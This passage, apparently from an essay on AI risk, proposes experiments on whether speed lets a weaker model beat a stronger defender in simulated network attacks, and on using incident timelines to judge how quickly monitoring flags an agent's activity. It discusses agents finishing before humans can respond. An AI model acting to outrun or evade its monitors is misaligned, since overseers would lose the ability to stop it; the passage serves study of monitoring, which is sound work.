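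The same simulation could measure how far speed makes up for intelligence, a question on which Gwern gives only examples. Researchers would have a weaker model attack a simulated network while a stronger one defended it, running the weaker model at 2, 5 and 14 times its normal speed. They should also swap the roles, since speed may help attackers and defenders differently. If the weaker model began to win at five times its normal speed, that would roughly show how much speed offsets the gap in intelligence in this kind of contest. If it lost at every speed tested, the defender's intelligence would matter more than the attacker's extra speed, at least up to 14 times.

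Real incidents could also provide evidence if companies published when an agent's activity began, when software first flagged it, when a person first looked at it and when it stopped. A long delay before the first flag would point to missing or weak monitoring. If software flagged the activity within seconds but the agent finished before anyone could respond, people would have been too slow.
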